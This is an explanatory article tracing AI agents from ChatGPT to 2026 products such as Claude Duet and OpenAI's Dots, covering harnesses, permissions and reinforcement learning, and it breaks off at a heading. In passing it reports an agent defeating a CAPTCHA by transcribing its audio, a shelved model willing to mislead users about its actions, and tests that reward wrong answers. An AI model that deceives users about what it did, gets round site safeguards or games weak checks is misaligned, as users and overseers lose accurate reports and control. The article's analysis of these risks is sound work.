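# From Chatbots to Autonomous AI Agents: Capabilities and Reliability

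## Writing text on request and carrying out a task

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a *chatbot*, the model answers each message with text and then waits for the user. This is how most people have encountered such models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An *agent* contains the same kind of model, but software runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a click on a button, receives the result, and chooses another action until it judges the task done. Companies now sell agents that log in to their customers' accounts and work unsupervised for hours. Whether that is wise depends on what these agents can do and how reliably they do it.

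### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text for a particular purpose. Even so, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, that a model has to absorb a good deal of grammar, fact and simple procedure to predict web pages, books and code well. To generate text, software has the model assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

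OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the company had trained GPT-3, its main model at the time, to predict the next word, which is different from doing what the user wants. In a sample that OpenAI published, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a list of further requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. That list is a reasonable guess about how a web page might continue after the first request.

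The remedy was a second, much shorter stage of training called *instruction tuning*. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, all of them text. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its score as the reward in a further round of training. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the problem had not been a lack of size. OpenAI estimated that the tuning took less than 2% of the computing and data of the first stage, and thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

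### A short story in verse

One of the sample requests that Ouyang and colleagues print is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Nearly 46% of the requests in their data asked for new text of some such kind. Suppose the user wants the story in iambic pentameter. An iamb is an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one, as in "above", and pentameter means five of them to the line. The poetry site Snakeskin has printed part of a machine-written poem from 2025 with the line "To fuse your arms, to still your missiles' roar", which keeps the pattern exactly:

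to FUSE | your ARMS | to STILL | your MISS- | iles' ROAR

Real poets bend the pattern, often by reversing the first foot, so a reader judges by ear as well as by counting.

Programs that wrote verse used to need a separate component for metre. *Deep-speare* (2018), which generated four-line verses, produced ten candidates for each line and chose among them using scores from a component that handled only pentameter. General-purpose chatbots wrote iambic verse so readily that they sometimes did so when it wasn't wanted. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 answered a request for a limerick with five four-line stanzas in iambic metre. Anyone who knows what a limerick is can see this mistake immediately and ask again in a few seconds.

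Chatbots can plan ahead when they write, as agents do. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 openly available models as they completed rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, the study altered the model's internal activity toward a different rhyme. This changed both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The models planned only one line ahead, but that is enough to rule out planning as what separates chatbots from agents.

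The story comes back as one reply. The user reads it and closes the window, whether or not they like it. A badly written line doesn't affect anyone's bank account.

### Cancelling unused subscriptions

Now suppose the user types "find and cancel the subscriptions I no longer use" and goes to lunch. Someone doing this properly would have to:

1. search bank statements and e-mailed receipts for payments that recur;
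2. work out which company, and which account, each payment belongs to;
3. look for signs of use, such as the date of the last login, and decide which subscriptions count as unused;
4. log in to each of those accounts, perhaps with a code sent to the user's phone;
5. find the cancellation page, read the terms, turn down the offers to stay, and confirm;
6. check that each cancellation took effect;
7. tell the user what happened, including what went wrong.

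This task differs from the poem in four ways. First, the steps depend on one another. If the agent ties a payment to the wrong account in step 2, it can carry out steps 4 and 5 flawlessly and still close an account that the user needs. Zhang and colleagues report that in early agents, a badly formed action, a missing observation, a failed tool call or an uncorrected intermediate error could make everything after it go wrong.

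The task also has effects outside the conversation. Deleting the chat will not reopen a closed account or bring back a discount the company no longer offers. Tidy Design's *What is an agent?* distinguishes tools that read the world from tools that change it. Steps 1 to 3 only read, so a mistake there does no damage until step 5 acts on it.

Vague instructions are harder to carry out when the user is absent. "No longer use" might cover a backup service that matters only when a disk fails, or a music account that the user's daughter listens to. A chatbot user would clear this up in the next message, but an agent working alone must either guess or stop and wait. The agent will also run into unexpected problems on web pages. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written before the agents of 2025 came out, gives the example of a holiday-booking agent that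 finds the best flight full and has to try another airline. Each time an agent adapts like this, it makes a decision that the user doesn't see. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, nevertheless told the magazine that the ability to adapt is essential for an agent.

Finally, the user cannot judge an agent's work from its reply. An agent might report "I cancelled four subscriptions" whether it cancelled the right four, the wrong four or none, so the user has to check the accounts or next month's statement. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers testing these systems have similarly moved from scoring the answer to checking whether files, accounts and records ended up in the intended state. Chatbots have some of this problem too. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models still added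 information that was not in the text 21% of the time (against 41% for GPT-3), and someone reading only the summary would not know. Such an error does harm only once a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts on its own errors.

### The parts of an agent

The model inside an agent still only produces text. The *harness*, which some writers call the scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and permissions and runs the model in a loop. When the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "open this page" or "click this button", the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. A *step* is one turn of this loop: the model's choice, the action and the result. A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the record of its steps. An *intervention* is any point during a run at which a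 human corrects, approves or stops the agent.

Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* stresses that changing an agent's model is very different from changing its harness, the software around the model. The model is a single file of trillions of numbers, and updating it is a big project, while the harness is ordinary software that a programmer can change a line at a time. A test result therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

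The *context window* is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Understanding Data, a site that explains such terms, calls it a hard ceiling and the main resource to manage when working with an agent. A short poem uses very little of it. In the subscriptions task, every statement, receipt and web page takes up space in the window, and once it is full, the harness has to drop or shorten something. If the harness drops the record of a cancellation from forty steps earlier and has stored no note of it elsewhere, the model cannot tell that the cancellation took place.

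The subject of a request does not determine whether a chatbot or an agent will handle it. For example, *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) describes a system that writes rhymed verse in Modern Greek by running a language model in a loop with a rule-based program that analyses the sounds of words. The share of valid output rose from under 4% to 73.1%.

### What counts as an agent

The definition used here is close to the one the programmer Simon Willison settled on in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM means large language model. Willison explains that the goal matters because it gives the loop a stopping point.

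A chatbot with a search tool is usually not an agent, because it runs one search, writes an answer and waits for the user to decide what happens next. But a chatbot that runs twenty searches before it replies, choosing each one based on the results of the last, is an agent while it does so. A fixed workflow is not an agent either, because a programmer has set the order of steps in advance (fetch the receipts, have the model label each one, send the user the list) and the model does its part without choosing what comes next. Understanding Data shows the difference by putting one refund e-mail through a workflow of four set steps and then through a loop that picks each tool based on what the last one returned.

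The whole field has not agreed on what "agent" means. Willison had avoided the word for a couple of years because everyone he asked meant something different by it. Less than three weeks after he declared the matter more or less settled, he was complaining about OpenAI's press material, which defined an agent as a system "that can do work independently on behalf of the user" and mentioned neither tools nor a loop. The definition in the subject's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is broader still. As Andrew quotes it in *What is an agent?*, an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it, which would include a thermostat. Russell told Scientific American that researchers have for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple ones. The loop definition is more practical than these because one can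 check it by looking at how the software runs.

### Three durations

Claims that an agent "can work for hours" conflate three quantities. *Task length* is the time a skilled human would need for the task. *Running time* is how long the agent's run lasts by the clock. Time *without human input* is how long the agent works between interventions. For example, a skilled human might need 90 minutes for the subscriptions, while the agent runs for 20 minutes and the user approves a list of cancellations at minute 8. The task length is then 90 minutes, the running time is 20 minutes, and the longest stretch without human input is 12 minutes.

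The *time horizon*, the most quoted figure in this area, measures tasks by how long they take people. It is the task length at which testers estimate that an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, and at the 50% rate it fails at such tasks as often as it succeeds. Some descriptions leave this unclear. For example, a chart caption in Zhang and colleagues explains the 50% horizon as "the median length of coding tasks that an agent can complete", without saying whose time the length refers to. A long running time is not necessarily a good sign, since an agent that keeps retrying a failed login also runs for a long time.

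### Capability and reliability

*Capability* is what an agent can do in at least some attempts. *Reliability* is how consistently it succeeds, including under changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are.

If an agent has an 80% chance of handling the subscriptions correctly in any one run, its pass@1 is 0.8. Over five independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@5 is the right measure for the poem, because the user can ask for five versions and keep the best. It is of little use for the subscriptions, because every run acts on real accounts and a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake.

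The arithmetic assumes that failures are random. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds for four users in five and always fails for the fifth, whose bank has an unusual login page. The average success rate is still 80%, but repeating a run no longer changes the result, so pass@5 and pass^5 both average 80% across the users. Many people would prefer this agent, since they could learn when not to use it. Neither calculation accounts for how much harm a failure does, and overlooking a magazine subscription is much less serious than closing the account that holds the family photographs.

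No single kind of study covers all of this. Theory can predict how the chance of success falls as steps are added, given assumptions about how errors arise and whether the agent repairs them. To measure how long a task an agent can complete, researchers need tests with known human completion times, and these tend to consist of tasks that a program can score. Running the same task many times reveals variation that a single score hides, and experiments that change one condition at a time can trace failures to causes. The people who asked for the work have to judge whether it is useful. Records of use show how long agents run unattended and when people step in, but a low rate of intervention may reflect users' choice of easy tasks or their inattention. A well-documented case shows that something can happen but is very weak evidence of how often it does.

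## The systems that moved from chat to action, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the program could not affect anything outside the conversation. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all offered agents that run on a computer in a data centre and keep working after the user closes the app. The products released in between differ in who chooses the next action, what the software can access, when it stops to ask the user, and how long it can keep working.

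### Plugins and AutoGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, for example to search a travel site for flights. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and the model chose whether to use one when answering a question. After replying, the model still took no further action until the user sent another message.

A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's new model GPT-4 in a loop. Research systems such as WebGPT and ReAct had already let language models search and act in this way. AutoGPT was among the first such systems that the public could try, though users had to install it and have a paid OpenAI account.

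An AutoGPT user gave the agent a name, a role, an objective and up to five goals. The program then had GPT-4 break the objective into smaller tasks and choose commands one at a time, such as searching the web or saving a file. By default, the program waited for the user to type "y" before each command, but a "continuous" mode removed that pause. Richards hoped this would let a model pursue long-term objectives and respond to feedback without constant human help.

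AutoGPT quickly became the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. People used it to research markets, compare headphones and invent recipes. One user named an agent ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The agent reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about humankind.

Users often found the agent repeating itself. It would search for something, summarise the results, and propose the same search a few steps later. Developers blamed its memory for losing track of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the "finite context window", which could make it "go off the rails". The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, which a few web pages would fill. Once the record of a search was no longer in the context window, the model was quite likely to choose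 the same search again.

AutoGPT cost money to run even when it went in circles. OpenAI charged at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input, so a step that filled the context window cost about 24 cents, and fifty such steps cost about $12. Mistakes also compounded, because the program treated its own earlier output as fact. When Will Knight of Wired asked it for a public figure's e-mail address, it failed to find the right one. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware thought AutoGPT "might be too autonomous to be useful", partly because it never asked the user to clarify what they wanted.

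AutoGPT had the loop but lacked most of what makes a loop useful:

- **A dependable way to issue commands.** GPT-4 wrote each command as ordinary text in a format that the prompt described, and a misplaced bracket could spoil the step. In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers *function calling*. The developer describes each available function, and the model, which OpenAI had trained for the purpose, outputs the function's name and inputs in a fixed structure.
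- **Room for the record of a run.** By late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a context window of 1.05 million tokens, according to Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, which is about 130 times what GPT-4 had. Anthropic also began summarising the earlier part of a long conversation when it neared the limit, a change that Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date to November 2025.
- **A place to keep work.** AutoGPT could save files, but a saved note helps only if the model opens it again. Zhang and colleagues describe how later systems keep files, logs and permissions in a lasting workspace, together with *skills*, which are reusable procedures that include checks and ways to recover from errors.
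- **Practice.** GPT-4's developers had trained it mainly to write good replies. Later models also had training in acting over many steps.

### Connecting models to other software

In October 2024 Anthropic released *computer use*, which let its model Claude operate a computer through the screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action, such as a click at a given position, and the harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. According to NZ Herald's *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users’ computers*, the feature went to developers first and acted with the user's consent. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said that Claude could do in two minutes some things that might have taken an hour. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic παρουσιάζει τον Claude, έναν AI πράκτορα ενσωματωμένο στον Chrome* reported the following year that tests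 at the time of the release had found the feature rather slow and unreliable.

An agent that works through the screen needs no cooperation from the website. This is useful when, for example, a company makes customers click through four pages to cancel, since that company is unlikely to offer software a quicker way. Anthropic published the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) in November 2024 for services that are willing to cooperate, where working through the screen is needlessly indirect.

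MCP is a shared format for connecting models to tools and data. A service runs a small program called an MCP server, which sends the harness a list of available tools. The list describes each tool and the inputs it needs. An e-mail service might list "search messages", "read message" and "send message". The harness puts these descriptions in the model's context window. When the model writes a tool call, the harness passes it to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

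MCP mainly reduces the amount of programming needed. If ten companies make harnesses and each harness has to work with a hundred services, building a separate connector for every pair takes 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each harness maker and each service writes its own side once, for a total of 110. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has also adopted MCP and now gives developers instructions for building MCP servers for ChatGPT.

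### The agents of 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which used a browser on OpenAI's servers to fill out forms and place orders. In February, OpenAI released deep research, which could search and read for up to half an hour before writing a report but changed nothing on the sites it visited. The same month, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which could edit files and run programs from a programmer's terminal (the window for typing commands to a computer). By default, it asked permission first.

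OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent had its own virtual computer. It could also draw on the user's Gmail account, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. When a site required a login, the agent handed control of the browser to the user. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of the team said it could handle tasks lasting up to an hour. In principle, the agent could attempt the whole subscriptions task, from searching the receipts to clicking "confirm".

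How often an agent should ask for approval was harder to settle. Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser, released to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, needed approval before any "high-risk" action, such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul de inteligență artificială Anthropic lansează un agent pentru browserul Chrome*. Three months later, Anthropic added an option to approve a plan once and let the agent finish without asking again. In February 2026, the desktop version of Claude Code gained a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions" that turns off every permission prompt, according to Product Compass' *Claude shipping calendar*. By then, when an agent asked for approval depended as much on the user's settings as on the product.

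### Always-on agents

Nearly all of these runs began with a user typing a request. ChatGPT Tasks, a test feature from January 2025, let users schedule a request for later or for every morning. In *ChatGPT Tasks turns the AI chatbot into a productivity platform*, a Tom's Guide reviewer scheduled a daily report for nine and complained that it included older stories.

OpenClaw combined a timer with a much more capable agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and it became widely known early the next year. People install the open-source software on their own computers and message it through apps such as WhatsApp. It keeps notes in files between conversations, and the timer starts the loop at intervals so the agent can look for things to do. In *How Anthropic is turning Claude into an ‘always-on’ agent*, Sawers (2026) credits OpenClaw with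 showing how a language model could operate a user's computer directly. The owner decides what it may access and when it must ask for permission, and it can keep running for as long as the computer stays on.

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, took about six months to stop depending on the user's computer. At its launch on 12 January 2026, it ran only on a Mac. It worked inside a folder the user had chosen, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February. In March it let users control Cowork from a phone and let Cowork click around the user's screen. On 7 July it introduced sessions on its own servers, so scheduled tasks could run with all of the user's devices switched off. In September it began making Cowork's abilities available in any Claude conversation. Big Technology's *The Chatbots and Agents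 Are Going To Merge* had predicted a merger of this kind in May.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. In April its programming agent Codex became able to schedule future work for itself and continue a task "across days or weeks", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). That period includes pauses, and the agent may run for only a small part of it. ChatGPT Work, which followed on 9 July, can work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

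The consumer products of late 2026 put these pieces together. Shivam (2026), in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, compares three of them:

- **Gemini Spark**, from Google, works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets in the cloud. It can, for example, keep a spreadsheet up to date from incoming e-mails. It asks for confirmation before spending money or sending an e-mail.
- **Muse**, which Meta launched in September, has a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a browser for opening sites and filling in forms. The user controls which apps it may use, and a separate system that Meta calls Sentinel monitors its behaviour.
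- **Dots**, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, each have a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications.

A Dot can also hand parts of a job to other agents. Shivam describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a Dot saw from the calendar that the user would be working through dinner and, without being asked, suggested deliveries with prices. Users can write their own rules for when a Dot must ask permission, but some actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, always need the user's consent, according to CNA's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

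| System | Who chose the next action | What it could touch | When it asked the user | How long it could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | The user | The conversation | After every reply | One reply |
| ChatGPT plugins (March 2023) | The model within a reply, then the user | Services the user had switched on | After every reply | One reply |
| AutoGPT (March 2023) | The model | Web pages and local files | Before each command, unless in continuous mode | Until the user stopped it or the money ran out |
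| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | The model | A cloud computer, websites, connected accounts | For logins and before consequential actions | Up to about an hour |
| OpenClaw (November 2025) | The model, after a message or a timer | The owner's computer and apps | As the owner had set it | While the computer was on |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | The model | A folder on the user's Mac, later much more | Varied with the settings | While the Mac was on; from July, with it off |
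| Gemini Spark (2026) | The model | Gmail, Docs, Sheets and other Google services | Before spending money or sending e-mail | With the user's devices off |
| Muse (September 2026) | The model | A virtual machine, websites, permitted apps | When a task needed a decision or approval | After the user closed the app |
| Dots (September 2026) | The model, sometimes through sub-agents | A cloud computer, over 4,000 apps | Before sensitive actions and under the user's own rules | Across ongoing projects |
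| Claude Duet (October 2026) | The model, often without a request | A cloud computer, over 6,000 connectors | Before sending, paying, signing or deleting | Across ongoing tasks, within the plan's usage limits |

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic announced a version of its Managed Agents that companies can host themselves, so that login credentials and session history stay on their own machines, according to Anthropic's *Articles*.

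### Claude Duet in detail

Anthropic opened Claude Duet, an agent app for professionals and small-business owners, to a waiting list of US subscribers on 21 October 2026. The app runs the model Claude Opus 5.5 on a cloud computer. It has connectors for services including Gmail, Slack, the payment service Stripe and the accounting program QuickBooks, and users can disconnect any of them at any time. The agent has its own browser for sites without a connector, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

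Duet starts with the memory, skills and connected apps already in the user's Claude account. Since August, Anthropic has shown users a list of what Claude remembers, and they can edit or delete any item. The list leaves out topics such as health and beliefs unless the user opts in. Users talk to Duet by text or voice in one continuous conversation, so they don't have to open a new chat or explain the background again.

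Each morning Duet sends a short briefing drawn from the user's e-mail, calendar and other apps. During the day it looks for anything that needs attention. The term "always-on" slightly overstates this, since Duet checks the accounts every few hours, according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*. An urgent message could wait most of the morning. The background checks also use part of the subscriber's allowance.

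Judging by Anthropic's examples, a typical job would start when Duet finds an unpaid invoice in QuickBooks during one of its checks. It would look up the customer in the sales database HubSpot, draft a reminder and show it to the user for approval. Duet needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. A separate tab lists the tasks in progress, and only the user can mark one as complete.

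Some actions are off limits to Duet even with the user's approval, including trading securities and transferring money between accounts. For purchases, Duet uses a virtual card that hides the user's real payment details, and it never directly sees passwords. *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet Personal Agent To Rival OpenAI Dots, Meta Muse* reports that a filter also blocks requests to share the most sensitive information, such as credit card numbers, and that Duet shares other private data only when the user explicitly tells it to.

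These rules leave some doubt about whether Duet must ask before cancelling a subscription in the subscriptions task. A cancellation is neither a payment nor a signature, and it might not count as deleting anything. Anthropic also promises more broadly that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Under that promise the user would see each cancellation first, but an agent following only the list of four actions might reasonably click "end my plan" without asking. Anthropic warns that Duet can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

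### What a launch can establish

Most of this history rests on what companies announced and journalists repeated. These sources are good evidence of dates and of what a company intended its product to do, but poor evidence of performance. The count of four thousand available connections does not show how often a Dot completes a job through any of them, and "for hours if needed" gives no typical duration or success rate. Even the dates need care, because a launch may reach very few people. Duet, for example, launched with a waiting list.

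The products had mixed results where outsiders could see them working. CNA reports that the agents repeatedly failed to deliver voice updates on stage at the launch of Dots, which an OpenAI employee attributed to releasing every update at once. Shivam notes that Meta has been testing a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse cannot complete, such as calls to book appointments. Amazon has blocked Muse from its marketplace, which shows that a site can refuse an agent even when the agent has its user's full permission. Amazon called Muse an unauthorised agent and objected to how it handled customers' credentials. Meta disputes the security concerns.

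The safeguards are equally hard to judge from a launch. A rule that an agent must ask before deleting data works only if the agent recognises a deletion and the user reads the request before approving it. The user also depends on the agent's account of what it did. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI shelved a more powerful version of the model behind them, saying that this version had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions.

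## How a language model is made to act over many steps

Claude Duet runs the same basic loop that AutoGPT ran three and a half years earlier. Much of the difference between them arises because developers now train models on whole runs and because harnesses have become much better at managing what the model reads at each step.

### One pass through the loop

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures. C builds the context, meaning the text the model receives. U carries out the model's action and records the result. T decides when to stop. If sₜ is everything the harness has stored at step t (the history, files, any plan, the remaining budget), one step of the loop is:

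cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ∼ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ∼ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The model π gives a probability to each possible action a, and the result of the action is o. At step t, the model receives cₜ and never sₜ, so it cannot use anything that C leaves out at that step.

Here is how part of the subscriptions task might go, in an invented run:

| Step | Model's reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
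| 1 | Recurring payments usually produce receipts. | search_mail("subscription renewed") | 14 messages from 5 companies, one of them a film service at $15.99 a month |
| 2 | The receipts don't show whether the user watches anything. | open_page("viewing history") | Last film watched: 3 February |
| 3 | That was eight months ago, so this one counts as unused. | open_page("manage plan") | A page with two buttons, "Take a break" and "End plan" |
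| 4 | I need to stop the payments. | click("Take a break") | "Your plan is on hold. Billing resumes on 1 December." |
| 5 | The plan is only on hold, so I should end it. | click("End plan") | "Your plan ends on 31 October." |

The model wrote the two middle columns and the harness supplied the last one. The model chose the wrong button at step 4 but could correct the mistake at step 5 because the harness had returned the full message. If the harness had returned only "click succeeded", the model would probably have moved on to the next company, and the payments would have started again in December.

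### From prompting to training

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early language model that worked this way. It answered questions by sending text commands to a simple browser, for example to search, follow a link or quote a passage. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do this first on recorded human examples and then with human judgements of the finished answers. It later used a similar method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

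In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method that needed no new training. They prompted the model with a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern. This loop of reasoning and acting has become so standard that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, classifies only one as mainly about the loop itself.

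Toolformer, published by Meta in February 2023, trained a model to decide when to call a tool. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, such as a call to a calculator in a sentence about percentages. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, then trained the model on the text that included them. This required very little human labelling, but the model learned only to make single calls and did not learn to use the result of one call in another.

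Like ReAct, AutoGPT relied on prompting. A prompt can explain the loop to a model but gives it no practice. Most web pages and books present finished work, and comparatively few record a failed attempt, the error message and the correction. Developers therefore began to train models on trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and observations. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this change from training on pairs of instructions and responses. A model can learn a good deal by imitating successful runs, but it will also get into situations that nobody recorded, and it has to learn to handle those from its own attempts.

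### Learning from whole runs

In *reinforcement learning*, the developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each run, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring runs become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for a trajectory, and R(τ) for its reward, which might be 1 if the task ended correctly and 0 if it did not. E is the average over all the runs that a model with those parameters might produce. Given the starting state, the probability of a particular run is a product over its steps:

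P(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | cₜ; θ) × P(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the model's choice and the second is the response of the harness and the outside world. Training changes only the first. If a website goes down during a run, the model may receive a reward of 0 for good choices.

The agent usually receives a single reward, at the end of a run. Suppose a run takes 60 steps, and the agent matches a payment to the wrong account at step 6 and closes that account at step 50. A reward of 0 shows that something went wrong but not where. The 43 steps in between may all have been sensible, given what the agent believed. A successful run can also contain a mistake that the agent later repaired. Researchers call the problem of working out which steps led to the result *credit assignment*.

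One common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several runs of the same task. Suppose two of eight runs succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The *advantage* of each run is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a successful run, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73;
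- for a failed run, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training pushes up the probability of every action in the two successful runs with a weight of 1.73 and pushes down the probability of every action in the six failed runs with a weight of 0.58, subject to some limits on the size of each change.

A correct early step in a failed run therefore gets −0.58, the same as the mistake that ruined the run. The method works only because such errors tend to average out. Suppose four of the eight runs tied the payment to the right account, including both of the successful ones. The average advantage for that choice is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58, while the four runs that chose the wrong account average −0.58. Training favours the right choice even though half the runs that made it failed. But if both successful runs also happened to open an irrelevant page, opening that page gets credit too. Distinguishing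 the useful step from the irrelevant one takes many more runs, and long runs require a lot of computation.

If all eight runs fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore need tasks that the model completes some of the time, and these are hardest to find among very long tasks.

An alternative is to reward individual steps. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematics experiment in which this worked significantly better than rewarding only the final answer, but it needed 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Collecting that many for every kind of agent work would be too expensive. Researchers have tried having models score the steps instead, but without an outside check these models tend to reward steps that merely look plausible. Other methods give credit to multi-step segments of a run.

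### Rewards that a program can check

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check of the result. In programming, the check can be a set of tests, and in mathematics it can be a comparison with a known answer or a program that verifies each line of a proof. These checks cost little to run, and the developer can restore the files afterwards and run the same task a thousand times.

The subscriptions task is much harder to train on. Nobody can cancel the same real account a thousand times, so a developer would have to build imitation banks, shops and mailboxes. A program could then check whether the right accounts had closed, but only if someone had already decided which subscriptions the imaginary user wanted to keep. A market report or a piece of advice is even harder to score. Human experts are slow and expensive, and if another model does the scoring, the agent may learn to write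 whatever that model scores highly. Training with verifiable rewards should therefore improve coding and mathematics more than work whose quality is hard to check, and an agent that is good at coding or mathematics will not necessarily be good at such work.

Even in programming, tests can accept wrong answers. Chen and colleagues cite an inspection of solutions that had passed SWE-bench, a popular set of real programming problems. Of the solutions inspected, 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak. If a developer used those tests to reward a model, the model would get full credit for wrong answers.

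A check of the result can also miss how the agent reached it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a web task in three harnesses. In all three, the model met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out, and stopped to ask the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run there, for a score of 0. The third automatically sent the model a message to continue working. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the puzzle, got past it and finished the task, for a score of 1. Li and colleagues did not train a model on these runs. If a developer did so and treated the three as a group, the run that got past the CAPTCHA would have an advantage of +1.41 and the other two would each have −0.71.

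### Reasoning and screens

Current models can write out long reasoning before they act, and developers have used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked to make that reasoning more effective. Reasoning before acting reduces hasty choices. At step 4 of the trace above, a few sentences comparing the two buttons might have prevented the mistake.

The extra reasoning can also keep the model on a plan that isn't working. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Reasoning afresh at every step also doesn't always improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite a study of data tasks in which agents that planned everything at the start, and replanned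 when necessary, were as accurate as agents that reasoned before each action, and used only a third to a half as many tokens.

When a service has no connector, the agent works from screenshots and clicks, which introduces errors that a structured tool call avoids. The model may misread a label or click just outside a button, or the page may change between the screenshot and the click. An agent that reacts only to the current screen may also fail to predict what a click will do.

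Web pages also use a lot of tokens. Wang and colleagues ran the openly available model Gemma 4 in OpenClaw on medical tasks. Runs that calculated risk scores from a patient's record used about 0.5 million tokens on average, counting everything the model read and wrote over all its steps. Runs on imitation hospital and insurance websites averaged 12 million, and only 4% of them succeeded.

### Keeping track of a long run

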